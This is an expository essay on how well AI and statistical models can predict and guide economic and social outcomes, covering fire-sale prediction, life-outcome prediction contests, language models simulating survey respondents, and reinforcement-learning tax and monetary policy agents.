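Financial regulators have a similar problem, because banks and funds watch what regulators measure. In *Financial Regulation and AI*, Clayton and Coppola (2025) asked whether regulators should use AI to predict fire sales despite this problem. In a fire sale, investors who urgently need cash sell so much at once that prices fall, which hurts others who hold the same assets.

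A neural network with about 3.6 million parameters was trained on quarterly records of which institutions held which assets. It represents each investor and each asset as a list of numbers. Over three rounds, it updates each investor's list using the lists of the assets that investor holds, and each asset's list using the lists of its holders. It applies the same rules to every investor, so it can handle a new fund without retraining.

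The network trained on about 14 years of data, starting in 2005 and ending no later than the third quarter of 2019. When Clayton and Coppola hid some positions in quarters outside the training data, the network's reconstructions had a correlation above 0.90 with the true values. Its predictions of trades in the following quarter were much less accurate. Their correlation with the actual trades was just under 0.30, so they accounted for about 9% of the variation. The network did about equally well on active investors alone, so it was not merely predicting the mechanical trades of index funds.

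Clayton and Coppola report that their network also predicted trading during the crash of early 2020 with "high accuracy", but they give no separate figure. This is their best test, because the crash happened entirely after the training data ended. But before training, they had subtracted the average change in holdings of each asset. The network therefore predicted which investors would sell an asset more heavily than others, not that a crash was coming or how much investors would sell in total.

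A newer version of the work, *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* (Clayton and Coppola, 2026), covers nearly $40 trillion held by funds and other non-bank institutions. In periods of stress, its model explains more than ten times as much of the variation in returns across assets as traditional approaches do. This is closer to what a regulator needs because it helps identify which prices will fall.

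#### What the regulator should do with the predictions

In Clayton and Coppola's theory, a regulator can tax the sale of particular assets during a crisis. The best tax depends on how much the tax would support the asset's price, multiplied by how much of the asset investors are about to sell. If the network predicts sales of $10 billion in one market and $2 billion in another, and the tax works equally well in both, the tax should be roughly five times as high in the first. If the tax has no effect on prices in the first market, the regulator should not tax sales there, however accurate the prediction is.

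They therefore propose that regulators use AI to predict where the forced sales will occur and how large they will be, and use economic theory and evidence on cause and effect to work out what an intervention would do. Accurate predictions are most useful in markets where the regulator already knows that its intervention works. The proposal assumes the regulator has this knowledge, which is harder to obtain than accurate predictions. Clayton and Coppola suspect that predictive models would help a regulator through the current crisis, but that it would learn little from them about the underlying causes, which it would need to know for the next one.

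Investors who expect the regulator to act on the predictions will change what they hold before any crisis starts. If intervention props up the prices of vulnerable assets, those assets become less risky to own, so investors buy more of them. This moral hazard is worse when the regulator can't control everyone who holds the asset. Investors may also avoid assets whose sale they expect the regulator to tax. That can help by reducing risk-taking in those markets, but Coppola warned in an interview with Gilson (*AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis*, 2026) that investors may instead take risks in parts of the financial system that the regulator can't see as well. The network's data would then make the system look safer than it is, as Goodhart's law predicts.

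Regulators sometimes pay investors to keep assets instead of taxing sales, and these payments normally encourage risk-taking. Clayton and Coppola found that using a purely predictive model does not necessarily increase this risk-taking. The model helps the regulator choose where to intervene without changing the average size of the intervention, and investors respond to the average. This result assumes that the predictions contain no information about how well interventions work.

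No regulator was acting on the network's predictions in 2020, so its accuracy that year is no evidence of how well it would predict the behavior of investors who knew about it.

### When feedback is small, and when it adds up

Many forecasts affect their outcomes so little that forecasters can ignore the feedback. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is 0.6 percentage points, about that of year-ahead US inflation forecasts between 1984 and 2004. The forecaster then raises the published forecast by one point. If b is 0.1, the outcome moves by 0.1 points, and ignoring this raises the typical error only to 0.61. If b is −0.6, the typical error rises to 0.85. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under their conditions, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so when feedback is weak, a retrained model ends up close to the best one.

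Feedback should be weak when few people act on a forecast, or when they can't act in time. A nowcast of output for a quarter that has already ended can't change that quarter's output. A central bank's inflation forecast can affect inflation, because the bank sets interest rates partly on it and firms may use it when setting prices. Past data give only limited help in estimating b, since the news that changes a forecast usually changes the outcome too.

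Feedback from many users of a model can also add up to a strong effect even when each user's effect is weak. Suppose 30 institutions use the same model, and each one's response changes the outcome by −0.05 × forecast. An institution that tested its own effect would find it negligible, but the total is −1.5 × forecast, which makes every retraining overshoot further. Using different models would not prevent this if the models all retrained on the same outcomes and learned the same average.

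If the 30 institutions used different models, their errors would at least differ and could partly cancel. If the errors were independent and typically one point, the average forecast would be off by only about 0.18 points, and the institutions' combined response would move the outcome by about 0.27 points. If they all used one model with a one-point error, their response would move the outcome by 1.5 points.

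There is little direct evidence yet on how shared AI models affect markets. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at MIT, described some experimental simulations at the Atlanta Fed's panel *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), held at a conference in May 2026. In one simulation, the market began to move in step and fall into repeated crises once traders using adaptive AI made up only about 6% of it. The simulated AIs could observe trading across the whole market and react immediately. Real trading systems have less information and differ more from one another, so the 6% figure is better evidence that a threshold may exist than of where it is.

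Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, doubted on the same panel that AI would make investors more alike. One online marketplace offers more than 4,000 datasets, and two funds with the same algorithm will get different signals if they feed it different data. But Foucault added that algorithms produce market data when they trade, and that other algorithms learn from these data, which could make the algorithms more alike again.

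Kedrosky also gave an example from prediction markets, where people bet on events such as whether an official will say a particular word at a press conference. Bettors overestimated the chance that words they had heard of would be said, so someone who bet "no" on every word made money. The profits disappeared about two hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported this, as people used AI to write programs that all placed the same bets. Morgenstern would have recognised this pattern, though he probably wouldn't have expected it to happen so quickly.

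Another of Kedrosky's simulations gave language models seven thinly disguised financial upheavals from the past hundred years. The models underreacted to the serious crises and overreacted to trivial problems. Hariom Tatsat, who works on AI risk at Barclays, recommended that banks use models from several vendors for important decisions. That would help with faults specific to one vendor's models, but Kedrosky attributes the underreaction to the human writing that models learn from. If he is right, models from different vendors may well share it.

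## How predictable are societies and individual lives?

Researchers who study people instead of whole economies can work with much larger samples. Surveys follow thousands of families for years, and some governments keep linked records on every resident. But the people in a sample live through the same years and recessions under the same laws, so even a sample of millions may cover only one or two regimes.

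*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest that tested how well such data predict individual lives. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families who had a child in large US cities around 2000, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. For half of the families, the teams also received six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, the household's material hardship, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken job training. The teams had to predict these outcomes for the other half.

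The organisers scored the predictions by R², the proportion by which the predictions reduced the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller, and 0.05 means it is about 2.5% smaller.

An ordinary regression with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. An expert had chosen the variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome or a close proxy measured at age nine. The teams used a wide range of methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, so a better method would probably not have helped much with the same data.

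Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested whether the organisers had happened to choose six unusually difficult outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, they predicted 484 outcomes from the same survey, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The median gain in R² over a regression on a single, automatically selected variable was 0.01.

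A few outcomes were fairly predictable, including the child's height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). But complicated models added little even for these outcomes. Predicting height at 15 from the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding height relative to other children at age nine raised it to 0.62, the same as the winning model. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and only half of the available families, and they leave open whether newer neural networks, pretrained on many other tables of data, would do better.

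### Where the errors come from

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades the Challenge's best algorithm had predicted badly. A girl they call Bella had a stable early childhood, but after the age-nine survey her father died and her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who got 1.75. That term he attended school online from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother ended this arrangement and his grades recovered. Another girl, Lola, did better than predicted, perhaps partly because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was young. The survey had not measured this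 kind of help.

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

prediction error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating their average

Researchers divide prediction error into two parts. No method can reduce the first, "irreducible error", without new information about each person. The second, "learning error", shrinks as more people join the sample. Asking each person more questions can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes learning harder. With 1,000 variables, a linear model that includes each variable and every pair of variables has 500,500 coefficients, and the Fragile Families Challenge's training data covered only 2,121 children.

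Irreducible error includes both unmeasured causes, such as Lola's neighbour, and chance events, such as a sudden death. The boundary between them isn't sharp, since medical records might have given some warning of a death. Predictions about a later period face another limit, which is change over time. An invented example shows how the three differ. Suppose that

outcome = x + u + e

where x is something the survey measures, u is a cause it doesn't measure, and e is chance. The three are independent, with variances of 1, 2 and 2. A model that uses x can reach an R² of 1/5, or 0.2, however many people are in the sample. If researchers add a question that captures u, R² can rise to 0.6. It can't go higher, because only chance is left.

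Now suppose x stops affecting the outcome after researchers have trained the model on x alone. The outcome's variance falls to 4, but the model still adds x to every prediction, so its squared error is 5. Its R² is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25, which means its predictions are worse than guessing the average. Data on more people from the earlier period would only make the model's estimate of the old relation more precise.

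Of the three limits, then, more data from the same period can address only unmeasured causes, and only if the new data include those causes. Recruiting more people and asking them the same questions reduces only the learning error.

The Challenge did not test for change over time. All the children were born within a few years of one another, and the teams trained their models on age-15 outcomes from the same survey wave they had to predict. Salganik and colleagues note that forecasting those outcomes from the earlier data alone would have been harder.

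### Four million people or a thousand

A Dutch contest tested whether a much larger sample would help. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some used national registers, which cover everyone's family, education, work, income and housing. Others used a survey that also asked about health, values and plans for children.

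The table shows how the best models did. The F1 score combines the share of new parents that a model identified with the share of its predicted new parents who had a child. A perfect score is 1.

| | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes in the training data | about 4 million | 987 |
| New parents the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Predicted parents who had a child | 55% | 91% |
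| F1, simple demographic model | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1, best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| F1, estimated ceiling set by chance | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The survey model's lead is smaller than it looks. F1 tends to be higher when the event is more common, and 22% of the survey sample had a child, compared with 15% of people in the registers. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this difference, the survey model's F1 was 0.63, no worse than the register model's. When they tested both models on the same people, the register model had the larger squared error.

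Training on more people improved predictions at first. With a training sample as small as the survey's, the best register model scored only 0.50. But the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people in the register data and about 1,000 in the survey. More advanced methods didn't help either. A transformer trained on life histories and a fine-tuned language model both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below the winning combination of decision trees.

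People's stated plans helped more. A model that used only whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64 on the survey data, and the two survey models that Sivak and colleagues retrained without this information did much worse. Adding the register model's predictions also raised the survey model's score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data. These results fit the earlier example, in which measuring a missing cause raises the limit on accuracy but a larger sample does not.

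Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating people who all knew whether they wanted a child and acted on it consistently. Chance affected only how long it took to conceive, whether the pregnancy lasted and whether contraception failed. The ceiling is a range because it is uncertain how many births result from failed contraception. It is probably too high, since real couples change their minds or separate. The best models fell well short of it, so chance in conception and pregnancy explains only part of their errors.

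The contest did not test for change either, because the models trained on some people's births in 2021–2023 and predicted other people's births in the same years. Someone making a real forecast in 2020 would not have known how the pandemic would affect births. Sivak and colleagues suggest repeating the contest with later groups of residents, which could show whether the causes of births are stable.

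### From individuals to whole societies

Chance matters much less for totals than for individuals. If each of the 5.9 million people in the Dutch registers independently had a 15% chance of having a child, about 880,000 would be expected to have one, and chance would typically move that total by only about 900, or 0.1%. But a change that affects everyone at once does not average out. When the contraceptive pill lowered Britain's birth rate, a national forecast was wrong even though it covered millions of people. Change over time is therefore the most important limit on predicting whole societies.

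Social scientists have not been very good at forecasting societal change. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments organised by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and co-authors. In the first, 86 teams received 39 months of US data and forecast up to 12 monthly series for the year from May 2020, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. The organisers compared the teams' forecasts with those of three simple methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The teams were significantly more accurate than all three methods on only one series, a measure of how strongly people associate careers with men or women. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four series.

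A second tournament began six months later with more data and 120 teams. This time the social scientists beat all three simple methods on five series, but on political polarisation their errors were about twice those of the straight-line trend. Only one of the first tournament's top teams was among the winners again, which suggests that luck played a large part. Teams did better when they had expertise in the subject, relied on past data and used simpler models. These results are hard to generalise because all 12 series covered the same exceptional period, the pandemic.

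Public opinion is easier to forecast when it drifts steadily. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports forecasts, registered in advance, for 60 questions in the 2021 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The forecasts were based on a theory that opinion moves towards the side with the stronger moral arguments. They typically missed by about 5.4 percentage points, slightly better than the 5.7 of a simple benchmark, but extending past trends did just as well.

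Even a very large stream of current data can mislead when behaviour changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from online searches and was faster than official reports from doctors. In the winter of 2012–2013, its US estimates were about twice the official figures. News coverage had probably led many healthy people to search for flu, and Google had also changed its search engine in ways that may have encouraged health searches. More search data would not have fixed the estimates, because the relation between searching and being ill had changed. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

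### Language models as survey respondents

Some researchers hope to predict how the public will react to something new by asking language models to imitate people. They give the model a description of a person, such as their age, education and political party, and ask how that person would answer a question.

In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups' answers. GPT-4 imitated people in each group, and the difference between its average answers was the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The later published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects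 and 119,330 participants and also reports a strong correlation.

Predictions can correlate strongly with real effects and still be the wrong size. If three messages actually move opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. GPT-4 made roughly this error. In a commentary on the published study, Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Halving the predictions would fix this only if the error is about the same for new topics. For now, GPT-4 is more useful for choosing which messages to test than for estimating what a campaign would achieve. Combining its predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

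The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, which is good evidence that lookahead bias does not explain the result. But some of these experiments may have taken place before the cutoff, when public attitudes were those the training text described. The test therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 can predict how people will respond after attitudes have changed. In 15 "megastudies", large trials that compare many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

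Two other tests do less to rule out memorisation, because the models may well have read some of the results during training. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology experiments with three language models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. The effects they produced were also larger than those in the original studies. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, reached 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from the economics literature that measured behaviour in everyday settings. Prediction was harder for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

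Training language models on people's answers can make them better at imitating people. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies kept out of training, the best model's spread of answers matched people's 36% more closely than before fine-tuning. Keeping whole studies out of training tests whether a model can handle new topics, but it doesn't test whether the model can handle change over time unless those studies are also more recent than the ones used for training.

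TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* reports that GPT-4 predicted the overall pattern of answers to newly invented questions months before anyone had answered them, so the predictions could not have come from memorized results. However, personality changes slowly, which makes this an easy test of whether AI can cope with change over time.

#### Copies of particular people

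In a more ambitious project, Park and colleagues tried to imitate individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people and gave each interview to a language model, which then answered the General Social Survey as that person. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), these agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers, an agent at that level would match 68% of that person's answers. Adjusting for people's own inconsistency is fair, because an agent shouldn't be expected to reproduce someone's answers better than that person can.

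The answers were new, so the language model can't have memorised them. But the comparison covers only two weeks, so it doesn't test whether an agent would still resemble the person after they lost a job or lived through a war. The agent's only information about the person is the old interview, so it would need another interview or a reliable account of how such events change people's views.

Other attempts to copy individuals have been less successful. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which "digital twins" did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitated. A model can predict group results well and still be wrong about many individuals. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a new tax, and a model picks 60 of the 100 at random as supporters. Its total is exactly right, but on average it classifies only 52 of the 100 people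 correctly. Those errors would matter to a government that wants to know who will refuse to pay the tax, and not just how many people support it.

Even group results can mislead. Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* lists several faults of simulated respondents, including too little variety, bias, a tendency to give agreeable answers and poor performance in new settings. Too little variety is a particular problem for policy, because the simulation may miss a small group of furious opponents when average support is lukewarm. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) concludes that simulated answers sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable, and mainly studies ways to use the predictions without replacing human subjects.

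None of these experiments directly tests whether a language model can forecast a shift in public opinion. Researchers could test this with models whose training text stops at a known date. The General Social Survey has asked Americans many of the same questions since 1972. A model whose text ends in 2013 could predict the answers in each later survey, and researchers could compare its errors with those of a straight-line trend. Each survey would provide thousands of respondents, but there have been only about half a dozen surveys since 2013, and several of the largest changes in opinion may have had the same cause, so the test would have few independent cases.

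## Can AI agents choose good policy by practising in simulated economies?

An AI system can also learn policy by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes an action, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. Computers learned to beat the best human Go players this way. But an agent may need millions of attempts, and many early ones are very poor. Nobody can rerun a real economy thousands of times with different tax rates, so the agent has to practise in a simulated one.

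Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that researchers who own the simulator can try any action and generate millions of simulated histories at almost no cost. But Rawat warns that the method depends on accurate simulators, and that an agent can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem.

### The AI Economist

The best-known early attempt began at the software company Salesforce in 2020. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple game in which four or ten workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some are better builders than others. Each worker wants as much money after tax as possible for as little work as possible. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and the workers share the revenue equally.

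The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement, and nobody programmed the workers' responses to tax. Skilled workers learned to buy materials and build, while the others gathered and sold. High earners also learned to earn more in some years and less in others, which lowered their total tax bill.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable, because every tax change alters what the workers should do. A worker who has not yet learned to earn much may stop working when taxes rise, and the planner will then learn the wrong lesson about taxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the penalty for working gradually, then added random taxes, and only later let the planner search for good taxes. Training took about a billion samples, or millions of simulated tax years.

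The planner's main goal was to maximise equality multiplied by productivity, or total output. Equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the money, to 1, when everyone has the same. If equality is 0.5 and total output is 1,000, the score is 500. A tax that raises equality to 0.7 but cuts output to 800 increases the score to 560. Multiplying the two is a value judgement, and a government that cared more about the poorest workers would want a different formula.

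Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. In a simpler economy where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner found almost the same rates. In the full game, it beat the formula by more than 12% with four workers and by 8.6% with ten. They gave the formula whichever estimate of how earnings respond made it perform best, so a bad estimate can't explain the gap. The formula leaves out the effects that workers have on one another. For example, when the tax on high incomes rose, the best builder bought less wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less.

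However, a simplified version of the US federal income tax often beat the Saez formula on this score. In one of the six versions of the game, the planner's lead over the simplified US tax was not statistically significant.

The rules of the game, the workers' preferences and the income brackets stayed fixed, and the reported scores come from the version of the game in which each planner had trained. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the training in one version, they got similar tax schedules. Schedules from different versions or goals were typically almost four times as far apart. They take this as evidence that the method adapts well, but it also means that changing which workers started on the richer side of a lake could change the best tax policy. They wrote that their conclusions were "not meant to be applied in the real world".

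Later projects kept the basic design. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) called its simulation a proof of concept and did not endorse using the learned policies in actual policymaking. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play the workers, and a planner adjusts a tax schedule based on current US brackets, waiting a simulated year after each change for the workers to adapt. *TaxAgent* (2025) uses a language model as the planner, and it outperformed the Saez formula in its own simulation. Language models may make more realistic workers because they are trained on text that shows how people think about work and tax. But they tend to exaggerate people's reactions when they imitate survey respondents, and a planner could learn from similarly exaggerated reactions in these simulations.

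### Learning to set interest rates

Central banks face a simpler problem, with one main instrument and a widely accepted goal. *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning* (Hinterlang and Tänzer, 2021) fitted two small models of the US economy, one linear and one a neural network, to the same 80 quarters of data from 1987 to 2007. In each model, an agent learned to set the interest rate to keep inflation near 2% and output near its sustainable level. The loss was the average of the squared deviations from these two targets.

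They compared the results with the Taylor rule, a standard formula from the economist John Taylor:

interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its sustainable level. With inflation at 4% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 7%. The simplest rule the agent learned in the linear economy gives 11.3%, while the simplest one it learned in the neural-network economy gives 6.3%. The data, the goal and the learning method were the same, so the difference of five percentage points comes from the choice of simulator.

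The Taylor rule's performance also depended on the simulator. Actual US policy had a loss of 1.91. The Taylor rule had a loss of 1.96 in the linear economy, but 7.36 in the neural-network economy. Hinterlang and Tänzer trace this to an odd feature of the network, in which higher interest rates increase inflation when output is below its sustainable level. They suggest that the network learned this from the 1990s, when cheaper computers helped lower inflation while the economy recovered. If so, the simulator reproduced a coincidence of that decade as if it were an effect of policy.

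The best learned rule, a small neural network, had a loss of 1.04 in the neural-network economy, about 45% below that of actual policy. But it sets lower interest rates when output is well above its sustainable level and inflation is above target, which is when most economists would raise them. This would have been a problem for a central bank using the rule in 2022, when inflation was high. Inflation never exceeded 4.2% in the data, so the agent may have had little practice with such conditions.

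Hinterlang and Tänzer kept the equations of both economies fixed whatever the central bank did, so the Lucas critique applies. They argue that the effect should be small because they compared policies within one regime. They also tested four simpler learned rules in 11 other models, mostly DSGE models in which people's expectations adjust to the new rule. In the table, a lower loss is better, and the last column shows losses relative to the Taylor rule's, which is set to 1.

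| Learned rule | Loss in its training economy | Loss in 11 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear economy, current data only | 1.80 | 0.88 |
| Linear economy, with last quarter's data | 1.87 | 0.79 |
| Neural-network economy, current data only | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Neural-network economy, with last quarter's data | 1.24 | 0.81 |

Three of the four learned rules beat the Taylor rule in unfamiliar economies, which is a respectable result. But of the two rules trained in each economy, the one that did better in training did worse elsewhere. If the loss also counts swings in interest rates, this holds only for the neural-network pair. A formula written by economists, which responds more strongly to inflation than the Taylor rule does, scored 0.85 and beat two of the learned rules. Hinterlang and Tänzer could not test their best rule this way because it was too complex for the linear versions of the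 other models.

More sophisticated learning methods have not clearly helped. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compared nine methods with the Taylor rule in a simulated economy. The best was one of the oldest and simplest, which keeps a table of how well each interest rate change has worked in each situation. Its average score was −615, give or take 310, so the ranking may not be very reliable.

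### Committees of language models

Some researchers simulate the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee instead. In *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), language models play the committee's members in a five-stage meeting. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), agents start with different beliefs about how tough policy should be, then debate. The agents in *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) read economic data and the Federal Reserve's reports from businesses around the country, discuss the options and vote.

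Hou and colleagues report 93.75% accuracy on the meetings of 2023 and 2024, which matches 15 correct predictions out of 16. A forecast that each meeting would repeat the previous decision would have been right 10 times. The simulated committee did better, but its language models may have been trained on text about some of these decisions.

These committees are designed to predict what the Federal Reserve will do, which is useful to a bond trader. Their score doesn't depend on whether the decision is good for the economy. A perfect imitation of the Fed's committee in December 2021 would have reproduced its belief that inflation would soon fall.

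### When the simulator is wrong

Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist does not suffer from the Lucas critique, because its workers adapt to every tax change. This is true within the simulation, where a planner that assumed workers would keep earning the same amount after a tax rise would soon be proved wrong. But the workers adapt according to the designers' assumptions, and real people may respond differently.

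For example, suppose a government wants a flat income tax to raise as much revenue as possible. Let e be the percentage by which people's earnings rise when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. At tax rate t, revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^e, which is highest when t = 1/(1 + e). The best rate is therefore 50% if e is 1, but 25% if e is 3.

An agent that practises in a simulator with e = 1 will learn to charge 50%, and one that practises with e = 3 will learn to charge 25%. Each will get a perfect score in its own simulator. The simulated workers adapt fully in both cases, so neither agent makes the mistake Lucas described. The training scores don't show which agent a real government should rely on.

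Another option is to train one agent in both simulators without telling it which one it is in. It will learn to charge about 40%, which gives the highest average revenue. The table shows how much revenue each agent would lose compared with the best possible tax rate.

| True value of e | Trained with e = 1 (50% tax) | Trained with e = 3 (25% tax) | Trained with both (40% tax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 4% |
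| 3 | 41% | 0% | 18% |
| 5 | 77% | 11% | 54% |

If the true value of e is 1 or 3, training in both simulators avoids the worst losses. If it is 5, an agent trained in both loses more than half the possible revenue, and an agent trained only with e = 3 does much better. Varied training helps when the real economy resembles one the agent has trained in.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) designed a test of this approach with a small language model and six simulated economies. The model reads the state of the economy and a summary of how economic news has changed, then chooses a policy such as a rate change. It trains in some simulators and then has to act in one it has not seen. Dubey and colleagues predict that training in several simulators will make the model more robust but "cannot remove model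 misspecification", meaning errors that come from the simulators' equations.

The scoring can also discourage an agent from intervening. If every intervention carries an immediate penalty but its benefits arrive several quarters later, the agent may learn that doing nothing is safest before it discovers a policy that works. The designers therefore have to choose how far ahead to count results and how heavily to penalise intervention, and these choices can affect the policy as much as the economics does.

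A collection of simulators may also be less varied than it looks. Dubey and colleagues' six simulators include the Smets–Wouters model and a variant of it, and at least three of the 11 models in Hinterlang and Tänzer's test are that model or direct extensions of it. Dubey and colleagues plan a further test on pandemic scenarios, but the outcomes used for comparison come from another economic model, not official statistics.

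Designers could try to estimate the simulator from data, but even centuries of data may not be enough to estimate a DSGE model's parameters accurately. They also have to decide how much the simulated people know. Most DSGE models assume that people understand the economy they live in. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) propose using reinforcement learning to model people who have to learn how the economy works from experience. This seems more realistic, but the designers then have to choose how fast people learn, and there is little data on that.

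### Choosing a policy from uncertain estimates

A policymaker can also skip simulated practice and choose a policy directly from the estimates, allowing for how uncertain they are. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) compares several rules for doing this.

Suppose inflation is 2 points above target, and a one-point rise in interest rates is equally likely to lower it by 1 point or to have no effect. The best single estimate is that the rise lowers inflation by half a point.

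A plug-in rule treats that estimate as the truth, so the central bank raises rates by 4 points. If higher rates have no effect, inflation stays 2 points too high. If they work, it ends up 2 points too low. The squared error is 4 either way, which is no better than doing nothing.

A Bayes rule minimises the average loss over all possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Here it gives a rise of 2 points. Inflation then either stays 2 points too high or reaches the target, so the average squared error is 2. The rule becomes more cautious as uncertainty about a policy's effect grows.

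Sometimes the data can't even provide the probabilities. A robust Bayes rule averages over what the data can inform and uses the worst case for the rest. In the example, suppose nobody knows how likely it is that higher rates work. If they have no effect, the squared error is 4 whatever the rise. That is the worst case for any rise between 0 and 4 points, so the rule gives no single answer. Kitagawa and Martinalli therefore also use regret, the loss beyond what the best policy would have achieved. Every policy has zero regret if rates have no effect, so only the case where they work matters, and the rule again gives a rise of 2 points.

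They applied these rules to US interest rates at the start of 2006, using a VAR estimated on data up to the end of 2005. Inflation was around 3%, output was above its sustainable level and the interest rate was about 4%. They used each rule to choose a path for the interest rate over eight quarters. In one version the central bank surprises people every quarter, and in the other it announces its plans at the start. The table gives the expected loss for each path.

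| Interest rate path | Surprise every quarter | Announced at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule | 55.3 | 68.6 |
| Plug-in rule | 66.2 | 179.5 |
| What the Federal Reserve did | 67.9 | 150.2 |

In the surprise version, the plug-in rule raises the interest rate to 15.2% in the second quarter, lowers it, then raises it to 16.2% in the seventh. In the announced version, it cuts the rate below 3% within a year. The two versions use different estimates of policy's effects, and the plug-in rule fully exploits any apparent effect, however poorly measured. The Bayes rule is steadier, setting rates above their actual path in both versions and later lowering them somewhat, though its rises in the surprise version are still large. The announced version needs to surprise people only once, but the surprise version has to do so repeatedly. Kitagawa and Martinalli point out that people would not keep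 being surprised by such moves, so the Lucas critique makes the surprise version's results doubtful.

The robust rules rest on much weaker assumptions about which past rate changes were true policy surprises. Both rules raise rates at first, lower them gradually, then raise them again towards the end. The version based on regret has an average worst-case regret of 26.5, compared with 49.5 for a plug-in version and 48.9 for actual policy. The version based on loss barely improves on its plug-in version (101.0 against 103.8), because its worst cases are mostly ones in which every policy does badly.

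The Bayes rule has the lowest loss in the table because it minimises that loss by definition. A fairer test draws thousands of possible economies from the estimates and gives each rule only noisy data about them. The Bayes rule did better than the plug-in rule in more than 99.9% of these economies in the surprise version and in 95.1% in the announcement version. A central bank can get much of the same protection by penalising large rate changes. When Kitagawa and Martinalli added a strong enough penalty to the surprise version, the two rules gave nearly the same path.

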